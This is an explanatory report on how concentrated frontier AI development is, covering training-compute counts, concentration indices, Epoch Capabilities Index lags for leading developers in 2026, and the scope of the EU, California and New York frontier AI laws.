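# How many organizations are at the AI frontier, and how concentrated is frontier development?

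## What is the AI frontier, and why does the number of organizations there matter?

The AI frontier is the highest level of capability that any AI model has reached so far, and a frontier developer is an organization whose best model is at or near that level. Few organizations qualify. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, and it requires computer chips in quantities that few companies can get. Some writers on AI governance argue that because only a few companies make the most dangerous systems, correcting those companies would be enough. Correction here means any change that makes a developer stop, delay or repair dangerous development or deployment, whether it comes from the developer's own management, a government or a supplier.

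Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that international governance "can focus on 5-10 of the biggest companies in the world" because frontier training needs huge, visible and expensive infrastructure. Belfield expected single training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, more than any academic group, open-source project or start-up could afford without a large technology company behind it. Belfield also compares AI with nuclear technology. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has between 6 and 59 worldwide. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples of developers that warrant supervision by officials with wide discretion.

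The claim needs three premises, and it fails if any one of them is false:

1. Few organizations are at the frontier.
2. They will stay few.
3. The rest cannot soon do the same harm.

A list of today's leaders can show whether the frontier is small now, but whether it stays small depends on what keeps it small. Belfield assumes that performance will keep rising with computing power, and concedes that the argument loses much of its force if scaling stops working, if algorithms improve greatly, or if developers learn to spread training over many sites. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) questioned the scaling assumption, citing reports that leading companies were struggling to get better models from ever larger initial training runs. The companies have continued to seek more computing power since then. *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a nonprofit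 research institute that tracks AI development, reports that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year as of November 2026. But high costs now do not determine who will be able to pay them later. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), a law review article, grants that the industry has "only a few players" but denies that it is a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several.

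The sharpest disagreement is about actors outside the leading group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from the view that any actor who builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would threaten everybody. Enforcement would then have to be global, and the number of current leaders only helps a regulator decide where to begin. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the leaders more weight. It suggests that a halt in the United States alone may be the easiest first step and could allow time for an international agreement. How much time depends on how far American companies are ahead and which other countries could compete, both of which the paper lists as open research questions. So the word "soon" in the third premise matters a great deal. If followers trail by nine months and keep their pace, stopping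 the leaders gives about nine months before the followers catch up to where the leaders stopped.

Having only a few frontier developers can also be dangerous. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that some risks arise because several companies compete to develop frontier AI. Three rivals may be easy to identify but hard to slow down, because each has reason to fear the other two. A single global project would remove the rivalry, but the paper warns that such a project could become powerful relative to any one of the states behind it.

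### From chips to a finished model

An AI chip is a processor designed to do enormous amounts of arithmetic in parallel. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes the many companies involved in producing one. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips and joins them to fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the factories need to etch the finest features. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain because American export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

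Rivals can share much of this chain. Google designs the architecture of its TPU chips, and Broadcom handles the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. According to Epoch AI's account of chip sales, Google DeepMind uses TPUs, and so do cloud customers such as Anthropic, which competes with it at the frontier.

The chips go into data centers, which are buildings that house computers and supply them with power and cooling. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the scale of one site, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene in Texas: as much electricity as Seattle uses, $32 billion in construction and equipment, about two years of building, and more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The largest owners of data centers, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. Some developers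 train on their own hardware and others rent it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main phases of training, pretraining and post-training. Developers and data workers first collect and clean a vast body of text, images and other material. In pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge, which post-training then refines. Developers show the model examples of good work, and they reward outputs that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. Post-training takes less computing power than pretraining but a lot of labor. Since January 2025, improvements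 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

Post-training also offers a shortcut called distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation helps other developers follow the frontier, but it cannot advance the frontier by itself because it needs a stronger model to copy from.

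The developer then decides who gets the model. Most leading companies keep the weights to themselves and sell access through an app or a programming interface. Others publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. A company can also use a model only internally, for instance to speed up its own research, and outsiders know very little about these models. Any count based on public releases therefore misses them, and the best may be some way ahead of anything released.

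### Measuring compute and capability

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Belfield. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's cluster had 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips with a combined peak speed of 7.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, the training would take 2.7 million seconds, or 31 days. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely reach their peak speed.

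Regulators have used fixed thresholds for training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, and 10^26 is another common threshold. A fixed threshold soon becomes a poor marker of the frontier, since the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The median projection in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has over 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030, but only 11 models in that year "near" the frontier, which the study defines as using more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Both figures count models, and one developer may own several. The study does not count post-trained variants of the same base model separately, and it cannot count unannounced models.

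AI hardware is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. The unit is somewhat crude because memory and the links between chips also matter, especially for running finished models. For example, Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold.

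Compute is an input, and two developers can get very different models out of the same amount. To compare the models themselves, Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners must compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates the capability C of every model together with the difficulty D and the steepness a of every benchmark, so that

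expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, a score of 150. When the index began, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the evaluator METR. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Epoch Capabilities Index* that developers can tune models to the tests, and that there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. If so, the scores understate the gap between open and closed models, and makers of open-weight models appear closer to the frontier than they are.

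Lag measures the gap between the leader and a follower in time instead of scores. It is the number of months the follower takes to reach a capability level after the leader does. If the leader first passes a score of 150 in August and a rival passes it the next March, the rival's lag is seven months, regardless of the leader's score by then.

### Measuring concentration

Ten developers of equal size and ten developers of which one does nearly everything are different situations, and a plain count cannot separate them. Economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares times 10,000:

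HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

A monopoly scores 10,000 on the index. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. If three firms have 50, 30 and 20 percent of a market, the index is 10,000 × (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 3,800, and the effective number is 10,000 / 3,800, or about 2.6. If the three firms instead have 80, 10 and 10 percent, the index rises to 6,600 and the effective number falls to about 1.5. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, which corresponds to between five and six equal-sized firms.

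The index gives small firms very little weight, a flaw that matters more here than in competition policy. Suppose a fourth firm enters the first of these markets and takes 1 percent, with the others shrinking in proportion. The effective number rises from 2.63 to 2.68. That is about right for prices, which such a small firm hardly affects, but it could be badly wrong for safety. If the newcomer can build a dangerous model with its 1 percent, the number of organizations to correct has risen from three to four.

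Results also depend heavily on how shares are defined. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures the market for AI models in three ways. The index is about 490, an effective number of 20 developers, when shares are based on how many models each developer released in 2025. It is 1,149, or about nine developers, when shares are based on usage on OpenRouter, a platform that routes users' requests to many companies' models. It is 5,539, or fewer than two countries, when shares are based on the developer's country. None of these is a clean count of frontier developers. The 2025 sample includes 164 models, which is a generous definition of "frontier", OpenRouter is one platform among many, and the country figure is based on only 23 models from part of 2026.

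### Four ways of counting organizations

The question of how many organizations are at the frontier can mean at least four things.

| Organizations that… | The count includes | The count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| have trained a model at a given scale | developers whose large runs gave weak or now outdated models | developers that got similar results with less compute, and undisclosed runs |
| are near the best capability | developers that caught up cheaply, for example by distillation | developers whose best model stays in-house |
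| hold the compute | cloud companies with no leading model of their own | developers that rent |
| can run a capable model | anyone with an open-weight model and enough hardware | users who reach a model only through its developer's service |

The number of organizations that have trained a model at a fixed scale can only grow, because any that have done so stay in the count, while the number near the best capability can shrink suddenly when a leader pulls ahead. Organizations that hold compute matter mainly as possible control points, meaning that they could stop or limit development by others, for example by refusing them chips or computing time. Organizations able to run a capable model are by far the largest group, and they matter for harms that require no new training.

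One company may appear in some rows and not in others. Oracle is among the largest owners of AI computing power but is not a leading model developer. Anthropic is a leading developer and has relied on other companies' clouds. Epoch AI therefore keeps separate records of who owns AI chips and who uses them. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts research, training and running models for customers as use. Ownership is easier to establish than use. Satellite images can reveal a large data center by its cooling equipment, but they do not show whose model is running inside.

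## How many developers have trained frontier-scale models?

By mid-2025, at least twelve developers had each trained a model with 10^25 FLOP or more, about half of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Only two or three of them had clearly or probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so both counts rest largely on outside estimates, which are sparse for 2026.

### Twelve developers above 10^25 FLOP

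The main public count is Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Epoch searched recent releases from leading developers, the top of benchmark rankings, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. It reviewed every recent release from seven companies with enough hardware for very large training runs (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance) and checked other developers more briefly. To find lesser-known developers, it looked more closely at any model that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to be above the threshold. For Chinese models, it searched two China-focused leaderboards and used a slightly lower cutoff, based on the scores of models known to fall just short of 10^25 FLOP.

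The search found 33 models.

| Developer | Models on the list | Largest run with a numerical estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3) |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4, speculative) |
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 (GPT-4.5) |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth, still in training) |
| Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| Zhipu | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 (GLM-4-Plus) |
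| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 (Doubao-pro) |
| Mistral | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2) |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 (Nemotron-4 340B) |
| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Metabrain) |
| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Pangu Ultra) |
| Inflection | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 (Inflection-2) |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models. Based on each developer's share of the models, the concentration index is about 1,370, and the effective number of developers is 7.3. The count of twelve depends heavily on the compute threshold. Raising it to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP would exclude Mistral, Nvidia, Aramco, Huawei and Inflection, leaving seven developers.

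The reliability of a compute estimate depends on what the developer disclosed. If the number of parameters and the amount of training data are public, the calculation is simple, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, so the estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from the training hardware and the length of the run, and Mistral Large's by dividing the known training cost by a cloud provider's rental prices. Anthropic disclosed only that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so the estimate ranges from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

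For some models, test scores are the only evidence of training compute. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models with known compute. It used the curves to estimate the compute needed for the undisclosed model's score on each benchmark, then took the median. Newer models get better scores from the same compute, so it fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama-3 family. When Epoch tested the method on held-out models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Errors of that size can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25.

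The method does not work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which score better by computing for longer when they answer, or for video models, which have no standard benchmarks. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo models are on the list because they outperformed Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and because both companies had enough hardware. Epoch AI classes ten of the 33 entries as speculative and only nine as high-precision. It found another 22 models that are probably below the threshold but could not be ruled out. In Epoch AI's wider database, *AI Models*, a "speculative" figure may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. These errors affect the number of models more than the number of developers, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could each lose several entries and still be on the list.

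The list is out of date, since in November 2026 it still had 33 models, the newest from mid-2025. Twelve is therefore a minimum, and the current number is very likely higher because anyone with a large data center can now easily do runs of this size. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site of December 2025 could complete more than 20 such runs every month. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months.

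Some strong developers are instead missing from the list because they used less compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave examples of frontier models from eight developers as of March 2025. Three of the eight (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent) have no model on Epoch AI's list, while the Saudi oil company Aramco has one.

### Who has passed 10^26 or 10^27?

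Grok-3 is the only model on Epoch AI's list whose training compute is clearly above 10^26 FLOP. Claude Opus 4 is on the list by inference. It is larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which probably took between 1 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch AI guessed that Opus 4 took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so it could be above or below the threshold.

Sources disagree on whether OpenAI has passed 10^26. The list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, well below that threshold, but *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on a draft of California's AI safety law, named OpenAI and xAI as the only developers publicly known to have passed it. Shen and Lim, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, counted three models above it shortly after California's governor signed the law in September 2025, and also named OpenAI and xAI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) said "only a few models" had passed it and expected other major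 developers to follow soon. So at the end of 2025 xAI was certainly above 10^26, OpenAI probably was, and Anthropic may have been.

No developer is publicly known to have used more than 10^27 FLOP in a training run. A summary of Epoch AI's findings from September 2026 lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 already held that record a year earlier, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10^27 FLOP by June 2027. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026.

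Part of the explanation may be that developers stopped making each initial training run larger than the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, although the trend of earlier GPT models would have taken it to 10^27 FLOP. Larger runs may also have happened without outsiders knowing. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model called Spud are plausibly the first models big enough to make good use of 10^27 FLOP. The commenter assumed that the best ratio is 120 training tokens per active parameter (one the model uses for a given token). With N active parameters, training takes 6 × N × 120N operations. Setting this equal to 10^27 gives about 1.2 trillion active parameters, which suggests a model with at least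 5 to 10 trillion parameters in total. This is speculative, and it shows only that a 10^27 FLOP run would suit models of that size. No developer is therefore publicly known to have reached this level, though perhaps two have. None of these counts includes secret state programs.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

The number of models above any fixed training-compute threshold grows over time. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, 11 models had been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and 81 had by 2024. By May 2025 Epoch AI counted at least 324, though better record-keeping may explain some of the increase.

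A relative threshold rises with the largest run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. Its median forecast is 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. Applying the same rule to Epoch AI's list sets the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of Grok-3's compute. Only five developers have a model with an estimate above that, namely xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Google qualifies only through Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023. The list puts the later Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and gives no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro or 2.5 Pro. Five is a better count than twelve of the developers training at the frontier in 2025.

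Kumar and Manning also estimate an upper limit on the number of developers at the largest scale. If the largest run takes a share s of all the compute used to train models in a year, at most 1/s developers can train at that scale. In 2023 the largest run, Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25 of a total of 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, or 37%, so no more than two developers could have trained a model that size. The share varies widely, from 46% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 15% for Google's Minerva in 2022. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to reach the largest scale, and named xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers. Of these, only xAI has a model on Epoch AI's list above 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

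Epoch AI's median forecast was 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch projected the size of the largest run from investment, the price of computing and the length of training, then estimated the number of smaller runs from how compute had been spread across models since 2010. In the median case, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and the largest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. If investment stalls at $30 billion, the forecast for 2030 falls to 61 models. If investment reaches $1 trillion and is spread over many developers, the forecast rises to 528. Kumar and Manning instead divided the world's total AI compute among models of different sizes and forecast a median of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 45 to 148.

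With about three months left before 2026, Shen and Lim could count only three models, compared with ten in Epoch AI's median forecast. OpenAI's choice of a smaller training run for GPT-5 accounts for some of the gap. Secrecy may account for more, because the forecast covers only models that are public and have a compute estimate. Epoch AI had already noted that frontier developers were publishing fewer training details, which also makes its forecast of 30 models by the start of 2027 hard to check. The shortfall is therefore weak evidence that the frontier is staying small.

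Epoch AI left the number of developers to future work. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 2.75 models per developer. At the same ratio, 200 models above 10^26 FLOP would come from about 70 developers. The actual number would probably be lower, since established developers keep adding models, but the cost of a single run will not keep it at five. *SB 53 FAQs* cites expert estimates in the high tens of millions of dollars for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which is too much for a new start-up but which many large companies could afford.

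### How many companies do the laws cover?

The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has the widest reach. Providers of models above it must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains. Epoch AI's list suggests that up to twelve companies had passed the threshold as of 2025, but Kumar and Manning give several reasons the legal number would differ. The EU does not regulate models that developers offer only elsewhere, such as in China. If ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu and Aramco all kept their models out of the EU, eight companies would be left. The rules may also exclude video models and models released before August 2025, but they could apply to companies that modify someone else's model.

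The European threshold dates from 2023. Experts and EU governments have urged the European Commission to update it, but according to Bertuzzi, the Commission had not committed to an update as of April 2026. The EU's lighter duties apply to all general-purpose models regardless of compute, so they cover many more models. When enforcement began in August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found the required summaries of training data for 39 models and judged that another 20 were missing.

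California's law, SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, as the National Law Review explains. It places the heaviest duties on those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, but legislators raised it to meet objections, according to a committee analysis by the California Assembly.

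Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. That figure is doubtful for late 2025. The article also says no model had passed the 10^26 threshold, in which case the law would have covered only companies with such a training run under way. xAI's Grok-3 had already used more than four times that much compute, yet the article does not name xAI. It does name Microsoft, which has no model on Epoch AI's list even at 10^25. The figure makes more sense as a guess at how many companies would soon qualify.

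In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of New York's RAISE Act that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act now has nearly the same scope, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the act exempts companies that only host other developers' models or build products on them. Large frontier developers must register with the state by January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among these developers.

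The best estimate for both states is about five companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. These are also the five developers within a factor of ten of Grok-3.

A compute test can miss risky models. The Carnegie Endowment points out that DeepSeek's models fell below California's threshold in 2025, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Regulators also depend on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the US federal government and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check a developer's compute figures.

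By December 2025, twelve companies had voluntarily published policies for managing severe risks from their models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Six of them are among the twelve developers on Epoch AI's list: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The other six developers on Epoch AI's list (Mistral, Inflection, Aramco and the three Chinese developers) had trained models above 10^25 FLOP without publishing such a policy.

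## How many developers are close to the most capable model?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the most capable public models in November 2026. Scores from August 2026 put two developers within three months of the leader, six within six months and eleven within a year.

### The ranking in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest ECI scores in November, according to Epoch AI. They also took the top two places on the Intelligence Index, a score that the company Artificial Analysis (2026) calculates from its tests of AI models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) names the same three developers and calls the frontier "largely a contest among just three companies".

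Google had only just returned to that group. In early September, Artificial Analysis ranked it seventh among developers, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI (xAI, now part of SpaceX), Moonshot and Z.ai, in that order. Google's best model ranked tenth, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). About two months later, Gemini 4 Carbon was tied for first place with Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*.

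xAI was further back. Gul counts it among the American frontier labs but leaves it out of the three-company contest. Its best model in August, Grok 4.6, had an ECI score six points below that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

### Measuring each developer's lag

A developer's lag is the release date of its best model minus the earliest date on which any model scored at least as high. A model that sets a new record has a lag of zero. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies essentially the same formula to open-weight models. For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has an ECI score of 157.3, on July 16, 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had scored 156.2 in February, and the first model to match Kimi K3's score was GPT-5.4 Pro, which reached 158.6 on March 5. Kimi K3 was therefore 133 days, or 4.4 months, behind.

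The table applies the method to scores that Epoch AI had compiled by September 1, 2026. The newest models in the data are from mid-August, so Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 are missing.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | Release (2026) | First model at that level | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | June 9 | Claude Fable 5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | April 23 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 |
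| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | July 16 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | August 2 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.9 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | August 13 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 5.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | August 5 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 5.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | August 12 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 6.2 |
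| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | 155.2 | August 13 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 6.2 |
| Z.ai, also called Zhipu (China) | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | June 16 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | July 15 | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 9.2 |
| MiniMax (China) | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | June 1 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 9.8 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 143.1 | June 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 14.1 |
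| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | April 28 | o1, December 2024 | 16.3 |

The table includes only developers with a scored release in 2026, because a model's lag is fixed at release, even if its developer never publishes another. Microsoft's Phi-4 was three months behind when it came out in December 2024. By August 2026 it was 31 points below the leader, so the three-month lag would no longer show how far behind Microsoft was.

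### How the count changes with the tolerance

Two developers in the table were within one month of the leader, and no others were within three. Six were within six months, and eleven within twelve. Seven developers had lags between 4.4 and 6.9 months, so moving the cutoff from four months to seven raises the count from two to nine. Four of those seven are Chinese, although Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

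The six-month count could change because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which puts its lag between 2.8 and 7.1 months if the earlier models' scores are exact. The count would fall to two, Anthropic and OpenAI, if every follower were at the bottom of its interval, and rise to eight, with xAI and DeepSeek added, if every follower were at the top. Both extremes require all the errors to go the same way, so the realistic range is narrower than two to eight.

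Lags also jump because the frontier advances one release at a time. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored 0.09 points more than GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model from December 2025. If it had scored 0.1 points lower, Meta's lag would have been 7.8 months instead of 5.9.

Google's position changed the most over the year. It led the ECI in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.3 months behind in February with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and was 5.3 months behind in August. Gemini 4 Carbon then tied for the top score on the Artificial Analysis index, so three developers were within one month of the most capable model late in 2026.

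A tolerance of about three months is reasonable for identifying developers that take turns at the top. GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted only a little over three months. With a one-month tolerance, a developer can drop out of the count because a rival released its model more recently. Counts with a longer tolerance are more useful for judging how long the leaders could halt before others caught up. A year-long halt would give all eleven developers time to reach the level where the leaders stopped, if they kept their pace.

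Measuring a lag in months can make a follower look closer than it is. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have been an average of four months behind closed ones since January 2026, but 8 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. One likely reason for the difference is that the lag in months is measured on the day a follower releases a model, when it has just closed part of the gap.

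### Why rankings disagree

The ECI gives more weight to benchmarks that separate models well. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult tests, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning programming tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles). A model that improves from an ECI of 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A good ARC-AGI result is therefore stronger evidence about a model in that range, while WeirdML can compare models over a wider range. Each model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes reveal little. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses no data on release dates or compute, so a developer's reputation for scale cannot raise its models' scores.

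Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so new results can change old scores. In successive datasets from 2026, it scored Meta's first Muse Spark model at 155.1, then 154.6, then 152.6. This 2.5-point drop equals about two months of frontier progress. In November, Epoch AI also replaced its statistical method with a Bayesian one to get better-justified error ranges.

The Artificial Analysis index uses different tests from the ECI. Version 5.0 combines nine, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, and five of them have the model work as an agent, for example on software engineering or scientific research. Some followers look much closer on this index than on the ECI. For example, yaroslavvb found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on this index 3.4 months after GPT-5.4's release, about half of GLM-5.2's lag on the ECI.

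The difference is larger for Kimi K3. In July, Artificial Analysis placed it within three points of Claude Fable 5, which scored 60. The next-best model in June, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 56, so Fable 5 was apparently the first model to reach Kimi K3's level, five weeks earlier. On this index, Moonshot would have been within three months of the leader in July, but on the ECI it was more than four months behind.

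Artificial Analysis scores are comparable only within one version of the index. Fable 5 had 60 points on version 4.1, while its successor Fable 5.1 has 50 on version 5.0. Scores also depend on how long a model is set to reason. Fable 5.1 scores 38 at its lowest setting and 50 at its second-highest, and this 12-point difference is four times the gap between Kimi K3 and Fable 5. Scores for one company's models can also be close. Google's launch slide for Gemini 4, which Willison reproduced, gave Carbon 60 points and the cheaper Neon 61.

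### Public and private tests

Developers can train on a public benchmark's questions, deliberately or by accident, but doing so is harder when the testers keep the questions private. A 2026 analysis of nine public and eight private benchmarks measured how much this matters for open-weight models. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5%, and found the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. For example, DeepSeek's R1 crossed several thresholds in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had crossed in September 2024, a gap of 4.3 months. The results include about 110 such comparisons.

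Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. The most natural explanation is that makers of open-weight models tune more to public tests, or filter test questions out of their training data less carefully.

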